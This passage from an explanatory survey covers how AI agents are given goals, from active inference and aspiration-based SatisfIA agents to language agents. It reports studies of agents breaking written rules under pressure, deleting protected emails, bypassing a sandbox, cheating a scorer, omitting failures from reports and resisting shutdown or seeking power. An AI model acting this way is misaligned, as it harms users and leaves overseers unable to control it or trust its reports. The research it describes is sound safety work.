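An agent can satisfy a preference over observations by getting the right observation without achieving the intended goal. Filan raises this problem with Kulveit, saying that if the brain predicts seeing a cup and there is a picture of a cup nearby, looking at the picture shouldn't count as success. The cup robot could similarly point its camera at a photograph of a shelved cup. The ambiguity term might not prevent this, since a well-lit photograph gives a steady image.

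Torresan and colleagues' agents had preferences over states instead of observations, so a photograph of the right square wouldn't have satisfied an agent that knew where it was. But this makes the goal depend on the agent's world model. An agent that mistakes the photograph for the square itself will believe it has succeeded.

### A proposal for safer general AI

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes building general AI systems from active inference agents that keep their beliefs and goals in ordinary language. Most active inference agents store these as tables of numbers, which Wen considers no more readable than neural network weights when the environment is complex. In this design, a language model writes and updates four kinds of statement: what the agent expects to observe in each situation, what its actions do, what it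 prefers, and what it assumes at the start. For example, an agent might prefer simple solutions that pass every test.

To choose a plan, the language model compares the candidates in words. It first weighs information gain against preferred outcomes, then ambiguity against risk. These two comparisons follow equivalent formulas, so they should agree, and the model keeps reasoning until they do. Higher-level agents pass preferences down to lower-level ones, with human values at the top. Errors at a lower level can't spread without a higher level's approval.

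Wen argues that this would be safer than reinforcement learning because people could read the agent's goals, and because an agent that minimizes surprise is naturally cautious and open to correction. Wen reports no experiments to support this, but proposes testing the design on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, and writes that the paper's predictions "remain hypothetical".

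Readable preferences would be an advantage if they really determine what the agent does. Wen acknowledges that research on the inner workings of language models challenges the assumption that natural language makes a system transparent. Agreement between two verbal comparisons is also weak evidence when the same model writes both. Minimizing surprise might not make an agent open to correction either. If it firmly expects to finish its task, an attempt to switch it off is a surprise, which it could reduce by resisting. Whether it accepts correction would depend on its preferences, which someone still has to specify correctly.

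Wen expects the agents to develop strategies for gathering resources and preserving themselves, and recommends watching how obsolete agents try to survive when the system phases them out. As safeguards, Wen proposes requiring agents to express such goals in language, as extensions of their stated preferences, and letting people audit the agents' records.

### Seeking control without a reward

Some researchers argue that curiosity could itself lead an agent to seek power. Their argument uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can bring about eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, and one that is switched off has none.

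*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) finds that maximizing empowerment is closely related to minimizing expected free energy. Without preferences, expected free energy reduces to negative information gain, so an agent that minimizes it seeks observations that reveal the hidden state. Empowerment has the same mathematical form, but measures how much the agent's plan reveals about a later observation. The two goals still differ, because an agent can learn about something it can't influence, as an astronomer does when studying a star.

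Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a stronger claim about AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable world and maximizes its reward. They argue that such agents seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it might bring. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions with the same immediate reward, one where it has many options and one where it has few. An agent that considers only immediate reward might be indifferent, but one that values empowerment chooses the region with more options.

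Hayashi and Takahashi's proof seems to support less than this conclusion. It concerns Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to approximate AIXI by predicting its own actions. They show that as its predictions approach the best policy, an estimate of its control approaches the true amount. But an agent can estimate its control accurately without acting to increase it. They report no experiments, and the agents they study still maximize a reward. The narrower point about curiosity is more convincing. Even without a reward, an agent that values information has a reason to keep its options open, since it can use access, time and working sensors to learn more.

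### Goal-models

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo takes a more general idea from this literature in *On Goal-Models*. A goal-model is like a world model, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be. Ngo contrasts this with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world and so usually has to rely on fairly simple features, such as how much people consume. He calls this "global but shallow". A goal-model is "local but deep" because it describes one ideal in detail but may offer little guidance about situations far from it.

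Ngo's example is someone who wants to build a great cathedral. The builder has a sense of how all the parts should fit together, but might be unable to score a different cathedral or choose between a 30% chance of one and a 60% chance of another. The builder just keeps working toward the cathedral they have in mind. A rocket locked on to a target similarly corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

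This works best close to the goal. A chief executive can steer a company, but a student who hopes to become one must first choose between very different plans based on how likely each is to succeed. A utility function seems suited to that comparison. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by protecting their picture of who they are, which would still make steering primary. Ngo calls the whole idea "inchoate" and doubts that a model that only generates observations captures what a world model is, since the interesting part is how its many pieces become consistent with one another.

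One reply to the post gives decision transformers as a simple working example. These networks learn to predict recorded behaviour. A user then specifies a good result, such as winning a game, and the network predicts what a player who got that result would have done. The method uses no utility function, but it can choose badly. Suppose people in the recordings used a careful grip in 10% of attempts and a hasty grip in the rest. The careful grip succeeded 90% of the time and the hasty one half the time, so of every 100 attempts, 9 succeeded with the careful grip and 45 with the hasty one. A network that imitates successful attempts would therefore use the hasty grip 83% of the time, even though the careful grip is much more likely to work.

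Another reply is that goal-models might help when an agent discovers that its picture of the world was wrong. A utility function defined over things that turn out not to exist stops working, while a goal-model that represents why those things mattered might let the agent repair the goal. This could be valuable in an agent that keeps learning, though its user might not choose the same repair.

Ngo thinks that part of what makes artists and architects great is their refusal to compromise on their vision. The same trait could be dangerous in a capable machine, because an agent that always moves closer to a single ideal never treats a result as good enough.

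## Aspiration-based agents: landing in a range and not maximizing

If an agent's goal is a range, any result within it is good enough. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs such agents and calls their goals aspirations. In one of its examples, the operators of a powerful AI system that manages the climate would ask it to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP, instead of maximizing some complicated function of temperature and GDP.

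An agent that aims for a range can choose a safer policy, because usually many policies land in the range while only a few maximize the objective. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) is a series of posts documenting a project to design such agents. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for goals that involve several quantities.

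### Metrics, totals and aspirations

The user first chooses $d$ evaluation metrics, which are quantities that matter for the task, such as the number of apples bought or the money spent. Each step changes the metrics by some amounts, called the Delta. The Total is the sum of the Deltas over a whole run:

$$\tau = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_{t-1}, a_t, s_t)$$

Here $f$ gives one number per metric for each combination of state, action and next state. The Total resembles the return in reinforcement learning, but it is a list of numbers, and higher values are not assumed to be better.

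The feasibility set of a state contains every expected Total that some policy could achieve from there. The aspiration is a set of acceptable expected Totals, and a policy fulfils it if its expected Total is in that set. The aspiration must be convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two acceptable points is also acceptable.

Suppose the user wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. With $o$ oranges, $a$ apples and a cost of $c$ euros, Dima and colleagues write this as:

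$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \geq 0;\; c \leq o + a = 10\}$$

Four oranges and six apples for nine euros would be acceptable, and so would ten oranges for ten euros. The user doesn't have to say how much an orange is worth relative to an apple, because the set already contains the acceptable trade-offs. But the user can't ask for "all oranges or all apples, never a mixture", because an agent that tosses a coin between ten oranges and ten apples has the same expected Total as one that always buys five of each.

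### Two actions and an aspiration of 5

Take an agent with one metric and one choice to make. Action A adds 2 to the metric, action B adds 8, and the aspiration is 5. Neither action gives 5, so the agent chooses B with a probability $p$ that makes the average right:

$$2(1-p) + 8p = 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An aspiration of 7 would require B five times out of six, and an aspiration of 9 would be infeasible.

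A range gives the agent more freedom. Suppose any expected Total from 4 to 6 is acceptable. The algorithm lets the agent pick any action, perhaps because it seems safer, and then makes that action as likely as the range allows. If the agent picks A, it takes A two thirds of the time, which brings the expected Total down to 4, the bottom of the range.

With more steps, the agent may not need a coin. Suppose it faces the same choice on two successive days and its aspiration is 10. If it chooses A on the first day, its expected Total can still be anything from 4 to 10, so 10 remains feasible. Its aspiration for the second day is then 8, so it chooses B, as a maximizer would, and the Total is exactly 10. The agent has to remember its aspiration between days, because the right choice on the second day depends on what it did on the first.

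The agent must also adjust to luck. Suppose it goes to a market that is equally likely to be well stocked, with up to 16 apples to buy, or nearly empty, with up to 4. Before it arrives, it can aim for any average from 0 to 10 apples, so an aspiration of 5 is halfway up the range. The algorithm stays halfway up the range in either case, so the agent aims for 8 apples at the well-stocked market and 2 at the nearly empty one, which averages 5. A person who wanted about five apples would instead buy all four at the nearly empty market and five or six at the well-stocked one.

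### Several metrics at once

With one metric, the feasibility set is the interval between what a minimizing policy and a maximizing policy would achieve. With several metrics, it can have a complicated shape with many corners, so Dima and colleagues use a simplex that fits inside it. A simplex is an interval for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. With $d$ metrics it has $d+1$ corners, each of which is the expected Total of one reference policy. The fruit task has three metrics, so it needs four reference policies. One might buy only oranges, another only apples, a third a small amount of overpriced fruit, and the fourth nothing.

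The agent finds these policies before it starts:

1. It picks a feasible point inside the aspiration, such as five oranges and five apples for eight euros, and a random direction.
2. Working backward from the last step, it computes a policy whose expected Total lies roughly in that direction from the point.
3. It checks whether any $d+1$ of the policies found so far have expected Totals that surround the point. If so, it keeps those policies and stops.
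4. Otherwise, it works out the direction from each expected Total found so far to the point, averages these directions, and looks for the next policy that way.

Then, at each step of the task, the agent does the following:

1. For each corner of the simplex, it lists the actions that could lead to expected Totals on the line between the centre of its aspiration and that corner.
2. It picks one candidate action from each list, and one more freely from all its actions.
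3. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the aspiration until the copy fits inside the simplex for that action, shrinking it if necessary.
4. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that the average of these copies lies inside the original aspiration. It gives the freely chosen candidate as much probability as possible.
5. It draws one candidate at random, carries it out and observes the new state. It then moves that action's aspiration to the corresponding place in the new state's simplex, again shrinking it if necessary.

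For example, suppose the aspiration is 4 to 6 and the freely chosen action can only lead to expected Totals from 0 to 5. The agent shifts the aspiration for that action down to 3 to 5. If a second action has an aspiration of 5 to 7, choosing each half the time gives an average of 4 to 6, which matches the original aspiration.

Narrowing the aspiration makes it easier to give the freely chosen action a high probability now, but leaves less freedom to choose among behaviours later. Dima and colleagues suggest gradually shrinking the aspiration to a single point, on a schedule that uses up this freedom evenly over the run.

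### Why the guarantee holds

If the world model is correct and the reference simplex overlaps the aspiration, the expected Total is certain to land in the aspiration. The proof works backward from the final states, where the future Total is zero and the agent has nothing left to fulfil. Suppose the agent can fulfil its aspiration in every state that might come next. The algorithm sets those aspirations so that, together with the step's Delta, their average lies within the action's aspiration. The average of the actions' aspirations in turn lies within the current state's aspiration. The agent can therefore fulfil its current aspiration too, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier step.

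This requires suitable probabilities for the candidates, which always exist because the centre of the aspiration lies inside the simplex and the agent has a candidate for every corner. Shifts toward the corners can therefore cancel out, like ropes holding a ring still by pulling it from all sides.

Preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. After that, each decision takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. If the aspiration is itself a simplex, the bound on decision time grows with the fourth power of the number of metrics, so doubling the number of metrics from three to six could make each decision 16 times slower.

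The number of states is still a serious obstacle. The algorithm assumes a finite world in which no state ever recurs. Engineers can prevent recurrence by including the time in each state, but this multiplies the number of states. The arm with ten million joint positions would have a billion states in a task of 100 steps. Dima and colleagues suggest estimating the reference policies with reinforcement learning instead, and report promising early experiments with one metric.

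They also tested how many policies the agent has to try before it finds a suitable set. The test worlds were random trees with ten steps, two actions per step and two possible results per action, which gives more than a million end states. They did 1,000 runs for each number of metrics $d$ from one to eight. The average number of policies tried was always below $2d+1$ (17 for eight metrics), which is the number they calculate for corners scattered at random around the target. They conjecture that the number grows in proportion to $d$ in other well-behaved random worlds, but have no proof.

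A second demonstration followed a single run on a five-by-five grid with two metrics and ten moves. The aspiration shrank smoothly to a point inside the original aspiration. Neither demonstration measured whether the agent was safer than a maximizer.

### Spending the freedom on safety

The agent's free choice among candidates is where safety comes in. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria that don't depend on the particular task:

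- **Low variance:** the agent prefers actions that keep the actual Total close to its expected value.
- **Information gain:** if the world model is imperfect, the agent may prefer actions that improve it.
- **Low disordering potential:** the agent avoids states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose.
- **Closeness to a default policy:** the agent prefers to act as people or other agents usually do in similar tasks.
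- **Randomness:** choosing at random among adequate actions may itself help, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

Disordering potential is the entropy of the sequence of future states under the policy that makes this entropy as large as possible. The agent can compute it backward from the end of the task:

$$H(s) = \log \sum_a e^{H(s,a)}$$

Here $H(s,a)$ is the expected unpredictability of everything that follows action $a$. If actions have certain results and the robot could bring about eight different futures, the disordering potential is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. Disordering potential is close to empowerment, but a high value counts against a state instead of in its favour.

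Criteria that consider only the next step can backfire. Suppose a robot has to pick ten apples in five days, can pick at most four a day, and prefers to do as little as possible each day. It picks none on the first two days and two on the third, so it has to pick four on each of the last two. The criterion was meant to avoid extreme actions but ended up forcing them, although two apples a day would have been enough. Farsighted criteria take later steps into account but require more computation.

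The criteria could also become objectives that the agent games. Disordering potential includes unpredictability that comes from other people, so a shop full of customers scores worse than an empty one. An agent that minimized it might keep customers out. Dima and colleagues recognize the general danger and advise against minimizing any of the criteria outright. They suggest adding them up with weights and making actions with a low total loss more likely:

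$$\pi(a) \propto e^{-\beta L(a)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an action with a loss of 1 is about seven times as likely as an action with a loss of 3. If those are the only two actions, the agent picks the safer one 88% of the time. But if there are a thousand actions with a loss of 3 and one with a loss of 1, it picks the safer one less than 1% of the time. A larger $\beta$ would fix this but also bring the agent closer to minimizing the loss and exploiting the loss's flaws.

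The agent uses this loss as a single score for the choices the task leaves open, but it has no such score for the task itself. It is reward-free in the sense that nobody has to supply a reward during training or planning.

### What an expected total leaves open

The agent with actions worth 2 and 8 fulfils its aspiration of 5 on average without ever getting 5. That might be fine for a household that buys apples every week and can store the surplus. It would be disastrous for the climate, where equal chances of five degrees of warming and three degrees of cooling give an expected warming of one degree.

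The variance criterion discourages such gambles but doesn't forbid them. Users can do better by making the metrics record events. If a metric is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value is the probability of the event. Dima and colleagues use this to set a minimum probability $\alpha$ for each of $k$ desirable events and a maximum probability $\beta$ for each undesirable one (a different $\beta$ from the one above):

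$$\mathcal{E}_0 = [\alpha, 1]^k \times [0, \beta]^{d-k}$$

The cup robot's user could ask for at least a 95% chance that the cup ends up on the shelf and at most a 1% chance that the glass breaks. The apple buyer could ask for at least a 90% chance of getting between four and six apples. With only the actions worth 2 and 8, that request is infeasible, and the user would learn this before the agent did anything. The world model would have to include a running count of apples in its state, which makes the model larger.

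A demanding aspiration can still force extreme behaviour. If the most reliable policy shelves the cup exactly 95% of the time, a robot that must reach 95% has to follow that policy, even if its safety criteria favour a different one.

The user must also choose the right metrics. The fruit goal sets no minimum cost, so a robot that stole ten oranges would fulfil it. Incomplete goals cause the same problem in classical planning. Because metrics can depend on actions as well as states, a user could add one that counts items taken without payment and require it to stay at zero. An aspiration defined only by outcomes is a consequentialist objective, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a theorem about the dangers of such objectives.

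The guarantee also depends on the world model. To find the range for a single metric, the agent computes a maximizing policy, even if it never follows it. Such a policy tends to exploit errors in the model, so the estimated top of the range may be too high. An agent that estimates it can collect up to 20 apples when the true limit is 10 will set its later aspirations incorrectly.

### Satisficers, quantilizers and decision transformers

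A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough by some measure. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies satisficers that choose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards and look for one whose observed average exceeds a threshold. The paper places the ideal threshold midway between the best and second-best true averages. Only the best option then qualifies, so a satisficer with a high enough threshold is looking for the maximum.

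SatisfIA distinguishes its agents from satisficers because a satisficer still has an objective where more is better, and just stops pursuing it early. A satisficer asked for at least 5 would accept 8 or 8,000. Dima and colleagues' algorithm represents "at least 5" as a range whose upper end is the highest feasible value. As the range shrinks over time, its upper end can fall below what later becomes feasible. An agent that starts as a satisficer may therefore stop accepting the maximum.

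A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what people would typically do. It ranks the actions by expected return and picks at random from the top few per cent of the distribution. Limiting the choice to the top 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely as before, so a disastrous action that people would take once in a million cases would be taken at most once in 10,000. This protection is weak if the base distribution contains many harmful actions. It also weakens if the agent makes a separate choice at each of many steps, since the factor of 100 can apply each time.

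A decision transformer, a network that imitates recorded attempts with a given result, can also aim for a middling return, but it isn't guaranteed to achieve one. If every recorded attempt scored 2 or 8 and a user asked for 5, the network would have no attempt with that score to imitate.

The differences are easier to see in a single choice between four actions worth 2, 5, 6 and 8:

| Design | What the user specifies | What the agent does |
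|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Nothing beyond the measure | Chooses 8 |
| Satisficer | At least 5 | Chooses 5, 6 or 8 |
| Quantilizer | Top half, with all four actions equally likely at first | Chooses 6 or 8 at random |
| Decision transformer | A return of 5 | Imitates recorded attempts that scored 5 |
| Aspiration-based agent | An expected Total of 5 | Chooses 5, or a mixture that averages 5 |

Dima and colleagues consider the goals of quantilizers and decision transformers too restricted for many tasks because they rest on a single measure. They consider the goals of active inference, which can be any probability distribution over observations, too broad to analyse easily. Aspirations are broader than the first kind of goal and narrower than the second.

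### Seeking power without maximizing

An agent can seek power without being a maximizer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that retargetability, a much weaker property, is enough. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

In one example, the video game character Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his utilities are 10 for dying, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. A maximizer goes left, but swapping the utility of dying with that of either fruit makes him go right. For any three different utilities, two thirds of the ways to assign them to the three outcomes favour staying alive, because living keeps two outcomes open and dying only one. With utilities of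 10, 5 and 0, the same fraction holds for a satisficer that accepts any utility above 8.

Their theorem counts possible settings without establishing how likely people are to choose each one. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems bear on how likely AI is to be dangerous soon.

Aspiration-based agents are meant to be easy to redirect, since a user can name a new range for each task. An agent that had been switched off couldn't reach many of those ranges, so these agents may tend to avoid shutdown and seek power. Safety criteria that penalize power in every task should weaken that tendency. Turner and Tadepalli note that an agent that does the same thing whatever its settings isn't retargetable, and fixed criteria make an agent somewhat less retargetable. But these criteria only help the agent choose among ways of fulfilling its aspiration, so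 they can't help if every way requires more power.

A moderate aspiration can also produce odd reactions to the possibility of being switched off. Suppose the shopping robot has an even chance of being switched off before it reaches a market where it could buy up to 16 apples. To keep its expected Total at 5, the robot will buy 10 apples if it gets there. It doesn't need to resist being switched off, which is an advantage over a maximizer, but the household gets either twice as many apples as it wanted or none.

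### Refusing, and a return to maximizing

The guarantee doesn't cover what an agent should do if its aspiration is infeasible. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem using the economist Reinhard Selten's separate theory of aspirations. Each goal has a current level and a minimum, called a survival floor. If some options meet all the current levels and no higher levels are achievable, the agent picks among those options by the priority of its goals, or takes a cautious standby option if it is very uncertain. If every option would breach a floor, the agent rejects them all.

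Heitzig's later work instead gives the agent something to maximize. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an agent that tries to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The agent receives no external reward and doesn't try to guess what anyone wants, but it computes its own reward and so has a single score.

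The measure of one person's power in state $s$ is:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V(s, g)^2$$

Here $V(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they had it. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has $\log_2 (4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$ bits. Squaring $V$ therefore makes reliable options count for more.

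Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a list of principles. To combine people's power, they use a formula that favours equality:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}$$

With $\xi = 1$, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2, while one person with 5 bits and another with 1 bit have a combined score of about 0.91. An agent guided by this score would have little reason to give more power to someone who already had a lot.

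In both papers, the agent maximizes softly, meaning it is more likely to choose actions with better scores but doesn't always choose the best. This should limit the damage from flaws in the measure, much as random choice does for aspiration-based agents. Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on utility. They expect it to give the agent reasons to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, but also to protect itself from harm and disempowerment, since an agent that has lost its abilities can no longer help people. The agent would then have to weigh its usefulness against a person's wish to switch it off.

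The 2026 version again assumes a finite world in which no state recurs, and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

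## Agents that take their goals as written instructions

Goals given as photographs, lists of facts, probability distributions or ranges all require users to put what they want into a special form. Most people who use AI agents today just write a sentence. These agents run on large language models, which are networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The agents don't compute a reward while they work, but rewards during training have shaped how they interpret instructions.

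### From a request to a series of actions

Suppose a user types "Put the cup on the shelf" to a language model connected to the cup robot. The software around the model gives it tools, which are commands such as "take a picture" or "grip the object at this position". The work goes like this:

1. The model reads the request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of the tools.
2. It drafts a plan in words, such as looking at the shelf, making room if necessary and fetching the cup.
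3. It writes a command for the first step, and the software carries it out.
4. The software adds the result to the text and images that the model reads. A picture might show a glass in the only free space on the shelf.
5. The model revises its plan, perhaps by adding a step that moves the glass to the table, and writes the next command.
6. The loop continues until the model writes that it has finished or can't go on.

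Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, write one turn of this loop as:

$$a_t = \text{LLM}(u, \omega_t)$$

Here $u$ is the user's instruction, $\omega_t$ is the latest observation and $a_t$ is the action. In practice, the model also reads a record of its earlier steps. The formula contains no reward and no planning cost. The network gives each possible next word a probability, but this doesn't measure how good the consequences would be. The model may write out two options and argue for one, but it doesn't have to score either.

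An agent that takes its goal as a written instruction uses no reward function when it plans. Some systems, however, have the model draft several plans and a second model rank them, which reintroduces a single score for comparing plans.

The user can replace the sentence at any time, as with a goal photograph. But the world model, the planner and the interpretation of the sentence are all in the same network, so nobody can directly read the goal the network has derived from the words.

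### What training rewards leave behind

A network trained only to predict text may continue a request instead of carrying it out. Developers therefore train it further with two kinds of reward.

One kind comes from human judgments, as in OpenAI's backflip experiment. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number $r$ that predicts their choices. The usual formula is:

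$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If answer A's reward is 2 higher than B's, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The other kind of reward comes from automatic checks, such as a program that gives 1 if the agent's code passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise.

Developers usually also penalize the network for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0$ is the original network and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, the best possible result of training is:

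$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y$ is the answer. Suppose a network has to report on a job it couldn't complete because a file was missing. Before training, its report mentions the missing file 90% of the time. The graders see only the report, and they give a reward 2 higher to a smooth report that omits the problem than to one that mentions it. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the smooth report by $e^4$, or about 55, so the network then omits the problem 86% of the time.

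The developer could then delete the reward model, and the network would still leave out the file, because the reward has already shaped its behavior. A user can't read or withdraw that influence. In this respect, a language agent is the opposite of an agent that explores without a reward and receives its objective later.

Developers adjust these rewards to improve behaviour as well as skill. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment improvements that extend to "our grading during reinforcement learning". In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

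Training can also make an agent's behaviour depend less on its instructions. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found that as training progressed, agents paid less attention to the words describing the task and more to the current observation. One plausible reason is that agents can often infer the task from their surroundings. If every training room with a book and a shelf comes with the instruction to shelve the book, an agent can earn its reward without reading the instruction. The paper's remedy is to change only the task description and penalize the network if its predictions don't change enough. This improved success on unfamiliar tasks.

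### Limits that nobody mentions

A sentence can imply more than its literal meaning. "Put the cup on the shelf before the guests arrive" suggests that the guests shouldn't find broken glass on the floor. People's writing is full of such assumptions, so a language model has had many chances to learn them. A classical planner without a symbol for "glass broken" has no way to represent this one.

Language models seem better at working out what a person wants than at discovering the constraints on how to do it. *FDE-Gym* (2026) tests agents that build a system for a client and can question the people involved. When the instructions left out the constraints, the scores of the three leading models fell by 0.28. Making the request vague, and then misdirected, lowered the scores by only another 0.04, although the uncertainty range for this second drop extends to 0.14.

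Part of the fall reflects the effort of asking more questions, since the models went from 4 to 7 per task to 11 to 13. But the systems they built were also worse. One interpretation in the paper is that agents that have to look for the constraints also discover the client's real aim. Even with every rule provided, no model scored above 0.82.

Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) compares constraints from the world with constraints from the user. For the cup robot, a full shelf would be a constraint from the world, and "don't touch the glass" would be one from the user. All the models had more trouble with users' constraints. Keeping an explicit list of earlier constraints helped the agents write plans that respected them, but hardly improved their final success.

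On a long job, the record of earlier steps can become too long for the model to read, so the software replaces it with a summary, which may leave out instructions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent whose user had told it not to alter or delete any email and to wait for confirmation. The summary left out this limit, and the agent deleted three messages. In classical planning, the planner checks an "always" goal in every state, so the goal can't disappear halfway through a plan.

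### Doing the task better and less safely

An agent can run into limits nobody mentioned simply by getting better at its task. Wan and colleagues study in-context reward hacking, in which a language agent improves its result by the stated objective during a single job while causing more harm. Let $\tau_1$ be the record after the first step and $\tau_t$ the record after step $t$. If $R_h$ is a person's rating of helpfulness and $R_s$ is a rating of safety, in-context reward hacking occurs when:

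$$R_h(u, \tau_t) > R_h(u, \tau_1) \quad \text{but} \quad R_s(u, \tau_t) < R_s(u, \tau_1)$$

The agent doesn't compute either number. It improves because it reads the results of its earlier attempts and tries something else.

In one experiment, four models repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement. Toxicity tended to rise in 55% to 85% of runs, depending on the model, compared with about half expected if there were no trend. In the other experiment, the models used simulated tools for tasks with risks such as financial loss or leaked private data. A language model judge found unsafe behaviour in 21.5% to 33.1% of these tasks.

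To reduce this, Wan and colleagues first ask the model to list three to five safety limits the user didn't mention, such as leaving protected files alone. The model then drafts several plans, combines and revises them, and picks one that balances safety and effectiveness. If every plan breaks the limits, the system stops.

This reduced unsafe behaviour to between 4.2% and 7.0% of the tool tasks, with little change in helpfulness. A simpler defence, designed to stop users from tricking models into harmful answers, also cut GPT-4's rate to 7.0%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 7.6 to 4.2.

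The result suggests that these models could name many of the unstated limits but didn't reliably apply them until asked. The evidence is limited because the models are old, and because one OpenAI model helped select the plans while another judged them, so the two may miss the same problems. Wan and colleagues also report two different rates for the full method on GPT-3.5, 7.0% and 2.1%, so small differences between methods don't mean much.

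### When the rules make the task impossible

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents limits that were written down but made the job impossible. There were three jobs:

- **Storage:** the agent had to bring a store of records below its size limit. Clearing everything it was allowed to clear wasn't enough, so it could succeed only by deleting records under a legal hold.
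- **Release:** the agent had to deploy new software, but the release manager hadn't issued the required approval.
- **Sharing:** the agent had to send a partner a customer list that included people whose details the privacy policy didn't allow it to share.

In each job, the agent could always stop, leave everything intact and report the problem. Lee and colleagues ran four models 288 times each, varying the pressure on the agent to persist and how closely a simulated user paid attention. In some runs, the instruction told the agent to see the job through, and the software urged it to continue whenever it tried to stop early, up to six times.

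Across the four models, the pressure to finish raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3%. The only commercial model went from no violations to 27.1%. The three models with public weights had these rates:

| User | Pressure to finish | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 38.9% |
| None | Yes | 68.8% |
| Says nothing, or only tells the agent to continue | Yes | 47–49% |
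| Expresses trust and tells the agent to handle it | Yes | 65.3% |
| Asks the agent to justify its last action | Yes | 41.7% |

The questioning user never mentioned the rule or warned about safety. Having to give a reason was enough to bring violations back to roughly their level without the added pressure. The runs with a user also included a one-time request for approval before the agent's first change, so the user's words may not explain the whole difference between these runs and those without a user. The comparison between the trusting user and the questioning one is unaffected, because both sets of runs included the request.

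Questioning an agent constantly is a lot to ask of people who use agents to save time. Lee and colleagues cite data from the AI company Anthropic showing that new users let its coding agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. They therefore also tried telling the agent to keep notes on what it was doing and why. With no user present, this reduced violations from 51.4% to 35.4% in the three models tested. The figure with a questioning user was 25.0%. One model kept notes every time but broke the rules as often as it did without them.

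The persistence prompts also improved the agents' solutions on a separate test of ability, so a developer who measured only that test would have good reason to add them. Lee and colleagues note that their users followed scripts and that prompts may not have the same effect as persistence acquired in training.

The jobs also show that an agent has to decide which text has authority. Developers train models to put a user's instructions ahead of text in documents, because attackers can hide commands there. In these three jobs, however, the documents contain the legitimate rules, so an agent that puts the instruction first breaks them. Lee and colleagues also describe an OpenAI evaluation with the opposite conflict. The model's instructions were to post results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's documentation called for a public submission. The model followed the documentation,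 and to do so it bypassed its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A fixed rule that always put instructions first, or always put documents first, would have failed in one case or the other.

In July 2026, agents in another OpenAI evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to solve their assigned tasks. In an interview published by Fortune on 1 October, Yann LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were badly designed (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). An investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). LeCun's description fits if the agents' task was to get a high score, but not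 if it was to solve the problems.

The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton agrees with part of LeCun's description but finds it alarming. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that agents at present mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them. Hinton sees the danger in the subgoals agents may derive from that goal, which is the worry about instrumental convergence.

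### Working for a grader

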